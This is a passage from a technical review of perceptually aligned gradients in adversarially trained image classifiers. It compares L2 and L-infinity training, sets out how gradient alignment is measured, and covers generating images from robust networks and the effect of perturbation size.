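# Which training methods and threat models produce perceptually aligned gradients

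## What aligned gradients are and how they are measured

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "dog" or "truck". Its input gradient consists of the derivatives of one of those scores, or of the loss that training minimises, with respect to each pixel value. An entry of 0.5 means that raising that pixel value by 0.01 raises the score or loss by about 0.005. The gradient has one entry per pixel value, or 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, so it can be displayed as a picture the same size as the original.

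When displayed as an image, the input gradient of an ordinarily trained network looks like noise. For many networks trained to withstand adversarial attacks (small changes to an image, chosen to make the classifier misclassify it), the gradient shows outlines and parts of the object in the photograph. Repeatedly changing the photograph along the gradient for another class can make it resemble that class. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. They were surprised by the effect because the training objective has no term for how the gradient looks. They still debate whether every method of making a network robust produces aligned gradients, or only some training methods and some kinds of attack do.

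### Gradients, threat models and adversarial training

Papers differ in which output they differentiate. Some use the loss gradient $\nabla_x L$ for the true class $y$. Others use the gradient of a single class score $z_t$, usually before the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. For the common cross-entropy loss the two are related by

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_j p_j \nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y,$$

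where $p_j$ is the probability the network gives to class $j$. Because the relation is linear, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, expect most findings about one kind of gradient to hold for the other. That is reasonable up to a point. When the network is almost certain of the true class, the loss gradient shrinks towards zero while the class-score gradient need not, and adding the same function of the image to every class score alters the class-score gradients without changing any prediction.

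A threat model is the set of changes an attacker may make to an image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a set $S$ of allowed perturbations $\delta$. Most experiments define $S$ by a norm and a maximum size, epsilon ($\epsilon$). The two usual norms are

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

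Changing 100 pixel values by 0.01 each gives an L2 size of 0.1 and an L-infinity size of 0.01. Changing a single value by 0.1 gives the same L2 size but an L-infinity size of 0.1. An L2 limit therefore lets the attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels, whereas an L-infinity limit allows a slight change to every pixel. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 unless the text gives another range, so 4/255 means four steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale.

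Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search the allowed set for a harmful perturbation. Its L-infinity form repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the allowed set. If the limit is 4/255 and a step has taken a pixel from 100/255 to 106/255, the projection sets it to 104/255. The L2 form follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, and shortens the whole perturbation when its length exceeds epsilon.

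Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

To train on a photograph of a dog, one uses PGD to find the allowed change that raises the loss most, then updates the weights so that the network still classifies the changed photograph as "dog". Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under an attack of a stated type and size. Mądry and colleagues trained networks against L-infinity attacks. Under the strongest attacks in their tests, robust accuracy was more than 89% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 46% on CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes).

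### The first observations

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) trained networks with a penalty on the input gradient and reported, as a qualitative impression, that the resulting gradients were easier to interpret. Later work mostly starts from an observation that Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) published in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which merges many animal classes from the photograph collection ImageNet into nine groups. On each dataset, they trained one network normally and others against L2 and L-infinity attacks. On CIFAR-10, L-infinity training at 4/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 92.2% to 86.5% and raised accuracy under attacks of that size from 0.08% to 57.8%.

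They then plotted the loss gradient for test images. The gradient followed edges and other visible features of the object in adversarially trained networks, but had no coherent pattern in ordinary networks. They only scaled and clipped the gradients for display. The caption does not specify which norm was used in adversarial training.

Their other test used PGD with a much larger perturbation limit than in training, enough to change the image visibly. Ordinary networks produced a noisy copy of the starting image. Networks trained against perturbations in either norm produced images with features of a different class, and these could often pass as members of that class. Tsipras and colleagues took this as evidence against gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradient attacks fail without making the model robust. A gradient that leads to recognisable images of another class is useful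 to an attacker. To explain the images, they argued that people do not react to the small perturbations used in training, so a network trained to ignore them too has to rely on features closer to the ones people use. They described the experiments as exploratory.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, turned the large-perturbation test into a way of making images. They trained one ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, per dataset. All the main results come from L2 training, on CIFAR-10, Restricted ImageNet, full ImageNet and three small two-class sets (horses and zebras, apples and oranges, summer and winter landscapes). To make an image of class $y$, they drew a blurry starting image $x_0$ from a normal distribution fitted to that class and used 60 steps of PGD to solve

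$$x = \arg\min_{\|x'-x_0\|_2 \le \epsilon} L(x', y).$$

Variants of the same procedure filled in missing patches, sharpened small images and turned sketches into something like photographs. The ImageNet classifier used to make the pictures was only 45% accurate.

The perturbation size in training and the one in image-making are separate settings, as the values in the two papers show.

| Dataset and attack norm | Tsipras and colleagues: training, then image-making | Santurkar and colleagues: training, then image-making |
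|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity | 0.3, then 0.3 | – |
| MNIST, L2 | 1.5, then 4 | – |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 4/255, then 0.125 | – |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.314, then 4.7 | 0.5, then 30 |
| Restricted ImageNet, L-infinity | 0.005, then 0.25 | – |
| Restricted ImageNet, L2 | 1, then 40 | 3.5, then 40 |
| ImageNet, L2 | – | 3, then 40 |

An L2 perturbation of size 3, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, changes each value by about 2/255, which nobody would notice. A perturbation of size 40 changes each value by about 26/255. Generating images therefore uses the gradient far outside the region that training covered.

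In the same paper, Santurkar and colleagues trained an L-infinity-robust classifier on only horses and zebras. It failed to turn zebras into horses because it appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky. They attributed the failure to the task, which a network can solve from the background. A poor result on this test can therefore come from the data as well as the training norm.

### Three phenomena under one name

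By 2023 the phrase "perceptually aligned gradients" covered several things, and Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, separated them.

One meaning of "perceptually aligned gradients" is highlighting, where the gradient at a single image is large on the pixels that people find relevant or, in a stricter version, on the pixels that distinguish the class. Tsipras and colleagues saw this in their gradient plots, and Srinivas and colleagues note that later work by Roy Ganz and others uses the term this way.

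Another is generation, in which following the gradient of a target class for many steps produces features of that class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) define aligned gradients this way in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* Generation demands more than highlighting because the gradient has to stay useful over dozens or hundreds of steps, mostly at points that resemble no training image, and has to differ between target classes. A gradient that traced the outline of any object present, regardless of the target class, would highlight the object well but would not produce features of that class.

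The remaining phenomenon is the sharper map that comes from averaging gradients over noise. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, worked with ordinary classifiers and computed

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x z_c(x + \eta_i), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

that is, the mean class-score gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the image. Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the clearest maps, and more than 50 copies brought little further change. They conjectured that the derivative of an ordinary network fluctuates sharply over distances too small to see, and that averaging removes the fluctuation. Since the average of the gradients estimates the gradient of the average, such a map is the input gradient of a smoothed network, a kind of robust classifier that Kaur and colleagues found to generate class features as well. The original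 network remains as easy to attack as before, so a clean SmoothGrad map is no evidence that it is robust.

### How the experiments measure alignment

Most of the early evidence comes from inspecting large-perturbation images. The experimenter picks a starting image and a target class, runs PGD with a large perturbation limit, and judges whether the result resembles the target. This tests generation directly and needs no reference model. However, the judgement isn't numerical, and it depends on choices that have little to do with the network under study. Kaur and colleagues got more convincing images by maximising the averaged class score than by minimising the cross-entropy loss of the same smoothed network. They also had to decide what counts as resemblance. Their synthetic "solar dish" had the right texture but didn't depict the object correctly, because it contained several overlapping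 dishes.

Automatic scores for generated images can disagree, so they are not a conclusive measure of alignment. On ImageNet, the images of Santurkar and colleagues had a better Inception Score (259 against 233) than those of BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. This score rewards confident and varied predictions by a separate classifier. Their images did far worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance (36.0 against 7.4), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the high Inception Score to their images being adversarial examples, which tend to carry over to other classifiers, including the one used to compute the score.

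Smilkov and colleagues showed that when a single gradient is visualized as a map, taking absolute values or capping outliers can change how the map looks, and multiplying the gradient by the image can add edges that are not in the gradient. They had no ground truth for a correct map, so they too relied on qualitative comparison.

Srinivas and colleagues replaced the eye with a reference picture. Their reference is the score, the gradient of the log-probability of the data, $\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)$, which shows how to change an image to make it more typical of real ones. They estimated it with a diffusion model, a generator trained to remove noise. If $D(x, \sigma)$ is the model's denoised version of $x$ at noise level $\sigma$, the score is

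$$\frac{D(x,\sigma) - x}{\sigma^2}.$$

Srinivas and colleagues then used LPIPS, a measure of image similarity, to compare the classifier's gradient with this score. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) calibrated LPIPS on human judgments in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. As *AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on detecting generated images, describes it, LPIPS feeds both images to a trained image network, records the activations at several layers, weights each channel by learned factors, takes the difference, averages it over positions and adds up the layers. A low LPIPS means the images are similar, so Srinivas and colleagues plot one minus LPIPS.

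This gives a number for every model, but the number inherits the weaknesses of the reference. What one would like to compare with is the gradient of the best possible classifier, which nobody has, and the score stands in for it. For equally frequent classes the two differ by a known amount:

$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\,\nabla_x \log p(x \mid j).$$

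The subtracted sum removes whatever the classes have in common, such as a shared background, but the score keeps it. A classifier can therefore gain similarity by matching parts of the image that do not help to tell classes apart. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) raises the related concern that a well-structured gradient may reflect a density model implicit in the classifier more than how the classifier separates classes. The paper interprets class-score gradients as gradients of that density model.

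The LPIPS comparison also has practical limits. Before running it, Srinivas and colleagues chose the diffusion model's noise level based on the visual quality of the score, using 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 1.2 for ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. For full-size ImageNet, they shrank the images to 64 by 64 to estimate the score, which discards fine detail. LPIPS is also based on judgments of how similar two images look, and a gradient rescaled for display is an unusual kind of image.

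Gradients can also be compared with the image's own edges, which takes less work because it needs neither a generative model nor human judges. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) observed that the loss gradients of robust networks on ImageNet concentrate at these edges. An edge measure compares the strength of the gradient at each pixel with how abruptly the image changes there. But the measure does not depend on the image's class, so a simple edge filter, which classifies nothing, would score close to perfect. Kim and colleagues cite Guided Backpropagation, a technique for drawing explanation maps, as a real precedent. It produces sharp pictures, but other researchers proved that these are partial reconstructions of the input, unrelated to the network's decision.

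Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether the gradient reflects what the network has learned, and for that they turned to two retraining tests from Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Remove and Retrain (ROAR) works as follows on CIFAR-10:

1. Rank the pixels of every image by the gradient.
2. Replace the top 10% with a constant value, train a new network on the altered dataset, and record its test accuracy.
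3. Repeat for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, with three new networks at each level.
4. Take the area above the resulting accuracy curve and subtract the same area for a random ranking.

A high score means that accuracy fell faster than it would with randomly chosen pixels. Keep and Retrain (KAR) replaces the lowest-ranked pixels instead, so a good ranking preserves accuracy, and the score is the area under the curve minus the area for a random ranking. Retraining is necessary because a network that has never seen images with blanked-out pixels may fail on them for that reason alone.

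Most of the trouble arises because the new network is not the one whose gradients are being evaluated. Hooker and colleagues point out that if several pixels carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) objects that the positions of the removed pixels can give the new network a clue to the class. Smoother maps also tend to score better. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), blurring one method's maps was enough to bring its CIFAR-10 result level with the two best methods, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in favour of blurry maps. A training method that gives smoother gradients may therefore do better in ROAR for that reason only.

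The last measure starts from the idea that natural images occupy a thin, curved region, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. Kim and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and rebuilds it, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the clothing dataset FMNIST. They attacked each classifier with L2 perturbations of size 12 (on pixel values from −1 to 1) and measured how far the attacked image $x$ lay from its reconstruction:

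$$d(x) = \|x - \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x))\|_2.$$

The distance was smaller for adversarially trained networks on all three datasets. It measures the gradient only indirectly, because it is computed from the image at the end of an attack, and Kim and colleagues left out attacks that failed to change the prediction. It also depends on the autoencoder, which may reconstruct smooth changes easily whatever they depict. And an image can lie close to the manifold without resembling the class the classifier now assigns to it.

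Srinivas and colleagues define a more direct version. They split the gradient into a part that runs along the manifold and a part that leaves it, then divide the squared length of the off-manifold part by the squared length of the whole gradient. This ratio is zero when the gradient lies entirely along the manifold. They prove that, for very small random noise, the ratio equals the network's sensitivity to off-manifold noise divided by its sensitivity to noise in all directions.

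### Why results under different measures cannot be pooled

A network can pass one measure of gradient alignment and fail another because the measures evaluate different things (a ranking, a single picture, or the end point of a long path). For example, if a gradient had the right strength at every pixel but random signs, an edge measure that uses only strength would rate it as highly as one with the correct signs. So would ROAR with pixels ranked by strength, but following the gradient would produce noise. Similarly, a gradient that matches a diffusion model's score could do well on LPIPS mainly because of the background and contain little information about the class.

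Even closely related tests can give different results for the same networks. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Kim and colleagues, ROAR and KAR scores generally rose with the size of the training perturbation, but the KAR scores for the plain loss gradients of L2-trained networks did not.

The measures also have no common unit. An LPIPS value depends on the diffusion model and its noise level, a ROAR score on the retrained architecture, and a manifold distance on the autoencoder and the attack size. A difference between two training methods is meaningful when one study has measured both in the same way on the same data. Across studies, one can compare only narrower statements that name the test, such as "L2-trained networks on ImageNet generate class features on inspection".

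## Training against L2 attacks and against L-infinity attacks

Tsipras and colleagues found recognisable gradients after training against either L2 or L-infinity attacks, but the two kinds look different. Kim and colleagues compared them on three datasets and at many perturbation sizes, and their results suggest that each norm has its own advantage.

### The comparison on small networks

Kim and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, FMNIST and CIFAR-10. Their pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so their perturbation sizes must be halved to match the usual 0-to-1 scale. They trained the networks only on attacked images, which they made with 40 steps of PGD. Some attacks maximised the cross-entropy loss, and others maximised an alternative objective by Carlini and Wagner.

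In the manifold test, the distance between attacked images and their autoencoder reconstructions shrank further as the training perturbations grew. Kim and colleagues used L2 for all the test attacks, whatever the training norm, because an L2 attack keeps the direction of the loss gradient, while an L-infinity attack distorts it. They drew no conclusion about which training norm brought the images closer to the manifold.

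Kim and colleagues offered a conjecture about why the distance shrinks. Images vary a lot in some directions of pixel space and hardly in others. An ordinary network can tilt its decision boundary along a direction in which the data barely vary without losing accuracy. The shortest path across the boundary then leads off the manifold. If adversarial training removes the tilt, the loss gradient, which is generally perpendicular to the boundary, points towards images of the other class. Kim and colleagues observed this with two clouds of points in a plane, where larger training attacks removed more of the tilt. They trained these toy networks only against L2 attacks, so the conjecture does not explain any difference between the norms.

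L2 and L-infinity training gave different results in the retraining tests, ROAR and KAR. Kim and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at L2 attack sizes from 0 to 1.6 in steps of 0.08. They give the L-infinity range as 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.002, but that would mean 200 steps, compared with 20 for L2, so the upper end is probably a misprint for 0.04. They ranked pixels by the plain loss gradient and also by the gradient multiplied by the image, which did better. ROAR and KAR scores mostly rose with attack size and fell as test accuracy rose. The plain gradients of L2-trained networks were an exception to both trends under KAR.

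Plotting the scores against accuracy gives a fairer comparison of norms than plotting them against epsilon. On that basis, L2 training had a slight advantage in ROAR, which removes the pixels ranked highest, and L-infinity training had a large advantage in KAR, which removes the pixels ranked lowest. Kim and colleagues concluded that gradients from L2-trained networks are better at identifying important pixels, while those from L-infinity-trained networks are better at identifying unimportant ones. This roughly matches their description of how the gradients look, with L-infinity gradients very sparse but discontinuous and L2 gradients smooth but less sparse.

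The KAR difference is more convincing than the ROAR difference, because ROAR tends to give smooth maps better scores whatever they show, and this could explain a slight L2 advantage. Both results come from a single small architecture that reached only 73.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, compared with 92.2% for the ordinarily trained network of Tsipras and colleagues.

### Why the norm changes the gradient

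A short calculation predicts the sparse look of L-infinity gradients. Write $g = \nabla_x L$ for the loss gradient. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g \cdot \delta,$$

so the attacker wants the allowed $\delta$ with the largest product $g \cdot \delta$. Under an L2 limit, the best choice points along the gradient, $\delta = \epsilon\, g/\|g\|_2$. Under an L-infinity limit, every pixel value can move by the full epsilon regardless of the others, so the best choice is $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(g)$. The resulting increases in loss are

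$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} g\cdot\delta = \epsilon\,\|g\|_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} g\cdot\delta = \epsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1.$$

In general, an attack limited to size $\epsilon$ in the $L_p$ norm raises the loss by $\epsilon$ times the $L_q$ norm of the gradient, where $L_q$ is the dual norm of $L_p$ and $1/p + 1/q = 1$. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives from this that training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images amounts, for small $\epsilon$, to adding a penalty of $\epsilon/2$ times the dual norm. With attacked images only, as in the experiments of Kim and colleagues, the weight is $\epsilon$. L-infinity training therefore penalises the L1 norm of the gradient, and L2 training penalises its L2 norm.

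A three-pixel image could have a loss gradient of $(3, 0, 0)$ or $(2, 2, 1)$. Both have an L2 norm of 3, so an L2 attack of size 0.1 raises the loss by 0.3 in either case. Their L1 norms are 3 and 5, so an L-infinity attack of the same size raises the loss by 0.3 for the first gradient and 0.5 for the second. L-infinity training therefore favors the concentrated gradient over the spread-out one, while L2 training favors neither.

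The two penalties also affect weak entries differently. Slightly reducing the last entry of $(2, 2, 1)$ lowers the L1 norm by the full reduction but the L2 norm by only a third of it. As an entry approaches zero, the L2 norm's pressure to shrink it fades, while the L1 norm's pressure stays constant until the entry is exactly zero. This would fit the KAR results of Kim and colleagues, since KAR depends on how well the gradient ranks the weakest pixels.

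For the simplest networks the argument is exact. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, analysed one-layer classifiers, whose input gradient is proportional to the weight vector $w$. With labels $y = \pm 1$, the loss under an L-infinity attack is

$$\ell\big(\epsilon\|w\|_1 - y\,(w \cdot x)\big)$$

for an increasing function $\ell$. When training updates a weight $w_i$, the term $y x_i$ pulls it towards the feature's association with the label, and the term $-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)$ pulls it towards zero. On average, features whose association with the label is weaker than epsilon lose their weight.

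Chalasani and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and found the same effect in two kinds of attribution map, Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP. L-infinity training made the maps much sparser than ordinary training did, with little loss of accuracy. It also made them sparser than an L1 penalty on the network's weights did, so in deep networks sparse weights are probably not the cause. Their evidence is limited to attribution maps, and because their baseline was ordinary training, it doesn't show whether L2 training would have had the same effect.

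*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) tested that directly. Its theorem covers two-layer networks and a close variant of adversarial training. As the data and the network grow and the perturbation size shrinks at a suitable rate, the trained networks approach a classifier with the best possible accuracy. Among all classifiers with that accuracy, it has the smallest sum of the average dual norm of its gradient and a measure of its complexity. For L-infinity attacks, the dual norm is again L1.

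To illustrate this, they built a two-dimensional dataset with a central square where both labels are equally likely, which means the data do not determine the boundary there. After L-infinity training, the boundary in the square ran parallel to the axes, so the gradient had only one non-zero entry. After L2 training, the boundary ran roughly diagonally.

They also measured the gradients of real networks with Hoyer sparsity, which depends on the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm. It is 1 when a single entry is non-zero and 0 when all entries are equally large. For the three-pixel gradients above, it is 1 and 0.09. Because it does not depend on the gradient's overall scale, training cannot raise it by shrinking every entry by the same factor. It rose with the perturbation size used in L-infinity training for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. In a separate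 comparison, L2 training did not raise it. This difference is the clearest evidence that the sparsity comes from the choice of norm and not from adversarial training in general.

An older result fits less well. In *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, Ross (2018) trained VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 with a direct penalty on the input gradient, using the L1 norm for some networks and the L2 norm for others. The L1 penalty protected somewhat better against an L-infinity attack, as the calculation predicts, but its gradients were not significantly sparser than those from the L2 penalty. Ross suspected that pixel-level sparsity may not be fully achievable or desirable in complex image tasks. Penalising a gradient and training on attacked images agree only to first order, so both findings can hold. But the first-order argument predicts sparser gradients in both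 cases, so it cannot be the full explanation.

A sparse gradient is not necessarily perceptually aligned. For example, a gradient that is zero everywhere except at ten randomly chosen pixels is extremely sparse but shows nothing recognizable. The dual norm explains why L-infinity gradients have so many near-zero entries, but not why the remaining entries fall on the object.

### Comparing perturbation sizes across norms

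Any claim that one norm gives better gradients also depends on the sizes chosen. An L-infinity perturbation is longest at a corner of the allowed set, where every one of the $d$ pixel values changes by the full epsilon. Its L2 length there is

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{d\,\epsilon^2} = \epsilon\sqrt{d}.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a corner of the L-infinity set with limit 8/255 is at an L2 distance of $0.0314 \times \sqrt{3072} = 0.0314 \times 55.4 = 1.74$ from the original image. For a 224-by-224 colour image and a limit of 4/255, the distance is $0.0157 \times 388 = 6.09$. The sign steps of L-infinity PGD move perturbations towards these corners, so many training perturbations will have L2 lengths close to these values.

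Researchers rarely match the two sizes, so the table applies the conversion to the networks of Kim and colleagues and to those in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022), which later compared training norms.

| Networks | L2 training sizes | L-infinity training sizes | L2 length at an L-infinity corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, MNIST and FMNIST (pixels −1 to 1) | 1, 2, 4 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | 1.4, 2.8, 5.6 |
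| Kim and colleagues, CIFAR-10 (pixels −1 to 1) | 0.1, 0.4, 1.6 | 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.28, 0.55, 1.11 |
| Boreiko and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 to 1 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| Boreiko and colleagues, ImageNet | 3 | 4/255 | 6.09 |

On ImageNet, the L-infinity network trained on perturbations up to twice as long as those of the L2 network, so any difference between their gradients could be due to the norm or the length. The lengths also differed in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Kim and colleagues, but not in a consistent direction. The smallest L-infinity perturbations were longer than the smallest L2 ones, while the largest were shorter.

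Matching the lengths does not make the two attacks equally strong either. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues propose the rule $\epsilon_p = \epsilon_\infty d^{1/p}$, which keeps the typical change per pixel constant and pairs 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with an L2 size of 1.74. But the L2 set of that size contains every perturbation in the L-infinity set and many others, including one that turns a single pixel value from 0 to 1. The L2-trained network would therefore face a strictly stronger attacker. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that the right threshold depends on how people perceive changes, and that finding a norm to capture this is a research project in itself.

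On its own, the claim that "L2 gradients are better than L-infinity gradients" therefore has no definite meaning. A comparison is more informative if it covers a range of perturbation sizes for both norms, or if it matches the networks on a measurable property, such as accuracy on clean images.

### Later comparisons and training against several norms

Boreiko and colleagues judged networks by the images their gradients generate. Starting from a photograph, they searched within a fixed distance of it for the image to which the network gave the highest probability of a target class. They did this for ordinary test photographs, with a likely but incorrect class as the target, and for photographs unlike the training data. They averaged the Fréchet Inception Distances of the two sets of generated images, because leaving the test photographs unchanged would give a good score on the first set alone.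 Lower values are better, and values for the two datasets are not comparable.

| Network and training attack | Clean accuracy | Average distance, L2 images | Average distance, L1.5 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 at 0.75 | 84.8% | 32.3 | 32.2 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 at 1 | 80.6% | 31.9 | 32.1 |
| CIFAR-10, L1 at 12 | 87.1% | 34.4 | 31.2 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity at 8/255 | 82.8% | 40.5 | 44.0 |
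| ImageNet, ordinary training | 76.0% | 40.1 | 29.8 |
| ImageNet, L2 at 3 | 57.9% | 15.6 | 16.4 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity at 4/255 | 62.4% | 22.0 | 23.8 |
| ImageNet, L2, then several norms | 57.5% | 15.5 | 14.8 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, then several norms | 57.6% | 15.6 | 15.1 |

The L-infinity networks did worse than the L2 networks on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the size mismatch is unlikely to be the main reason, because the L-infinity network's clean accuracy lies between those of the two L2 networks in the table, yet its images score about eight points worse than theirs in the L2 column. Boreiko and colleagues inspected the images and thought the L1-trained network produced the best ones among the small CIFAR-10 networks, but the automatic score does not support this for L2 images.

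However, the test tends to favor L2-trained networks. Boreiko and colleagues made the images under L2 and L1.5 limits, where the L-infinity networks are least robust. The ImageNet network trained at 4/255 was exposed to perturbations of L2 length up to 6.09, yet it classified only 18.3% of images correctly under an L2 attack of size 2, compared with 45.7% for the L2-trained network. An L2 attack can concentrate the change on a few pixels, which L-infinity training at 4/255 never allows. The comparison did not include images made under an L-infinity limit, which might have ranked the networks differently.

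Training against several norms removed the gap. Boreiko and colleagues trained the finished ImageNet networks further against L1 attacks of size 255 and L-infinity attacks of size 4/255. One additional epoch brought the L-infinity network from 22.0 to 15.6 on L2 images, level with the L2 network. It also raised the network's accuracy under the L2 attack from 18.3% to 44.5%, although the added training used no L2 attacks. Clean accuracy fell by almost five points, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger attacker in general and not from the mixture of norms.

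A large CIFAR-10 network, already trained against L2 attacks, gives cleaner evidence for the mixture. Fine-tuning it against several norms improved its average score on L2 images from 34.9 to 26.7, even though its accuracy under an L2 attack fell slightly, from 81.7% to 79.2%. Image quality must therefore depend on more than robustness in the norm used to generate the images.

### The norm used to make the image

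The norm matters again when someone uses a trained network to make a picture, because the same gradient yields different pictures under different norms. For the three-pixel gradient $(2, 2, 1)$, the best small L2 step changes the last pixel half as much as each of the other two. The best L-infinity step changes all three equally, and the best L1 step puts the entire change into one of the first two.

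Tsipras and colleagues made images under the same norm they used for training, so their images don't show which effects come from the training norm and which from the image-making norm. Boreiko and colleagues separated the two by making images under L1, L1.5 and L2 limits with a single network, the L2-trained ImageNet network with several-norm fine-tuning. The L1 images had isolated pixels in unnatural colours, while the L2 images had changes all over the background. Under the L1.5 limit, the changes were sparse and stayed mostly on the object.

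They then asked 18 machine-learning researchers to judge images for 94 target cases. The participants rated 38.2% of the L1.5 images realistic, compared with 33.8% for L2 and 23.5% for L1. They saw meaningful features of the target class in 63.1% of the L1.5 images, nearly the same as for L2 (64.0%), and in 37.5% of the L1 images. The network was the same for all of these images, so a scattered or tidy appearance is weak evidence about how a network was trained.

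### Why image-making work mostly uses L2 networks

Most work on generating images from robust classifiers uses L2-trained networks, as Santurkar and colleagues did for their main results. Precedent seems to be a large part of the reason. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, call robustness to L2 perturbations a necessary requirement for such images, and cite earlier reports that L2-robust models have "generative properties". L2 steps also have a practical advantage for generating images. They follow the gradient itself, so pixels with small gradient entries barely change, whereas sign steps alter the background as much as the object. This favours L2 training only if a network produces its best images with steps in the norm it was trained on.

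Boreiko and colleagues tested this choice directly, though only after the practice was established. Their results support L2 over L-infinity training for images made under L2 or L1.5 limits, but they don't show that L2 training is the best option, since fine-tuning against several norms did as well or better. Other training choices can also matter more than the norm. On CIFAR-10, their best average on L2 images, 19.1, came from a network trained against L2 attacks on both ordinary photographs and images from outside the dataset. The large L2-trained network that scored 34.9 used the same perturbation size, 0.5, but a different architecture and different additional data.

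The preference for L2 continues in recent work. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) use a robust network's internal features to measure distances between images, then guide an image generator along short paths under that measure. They compared a convolutional network with a transformer and tried features from early and late layers. Both networks were trained against L2 attacks of size 3, so the experiment does not show whether L-infinity training or training against several norms would have worked better.

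## How large the training perturbation has to be

Training against larger perturbations makes a network more robust but less accurate on unaltered images, so it is useful to know the smallest perturbation that produces aligned gradients and whether larger ones improve them further. Two studies seem to disagree. In one, perturbations too small to reduce accuracy were enough to make the gradients look aligned. In the other, the gradients' similarity to a reference picture rose gradually with training strength, peaked and then fell.

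### Small perturbations, judged by eye

In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) trained wide residual networks (WRN-28-10) against L-infinity attacks of four sizes on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They then attacked the CIFAR-10 networks with ten steps of PGD.

| Training size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack at 4/255 | Accuracy under attack at 8/255 |
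|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

Training at 1/255 did not reduce clean accuracy and gave almost no protection against perturbations of 8/255. Yet when Aggarwal and colleagues plotted the gradients as Tsipras and colleagues had, the gradients of all four adversarially trained networks followed the objects in the images. The ordinary network's gradients looked like noise laid over the image.

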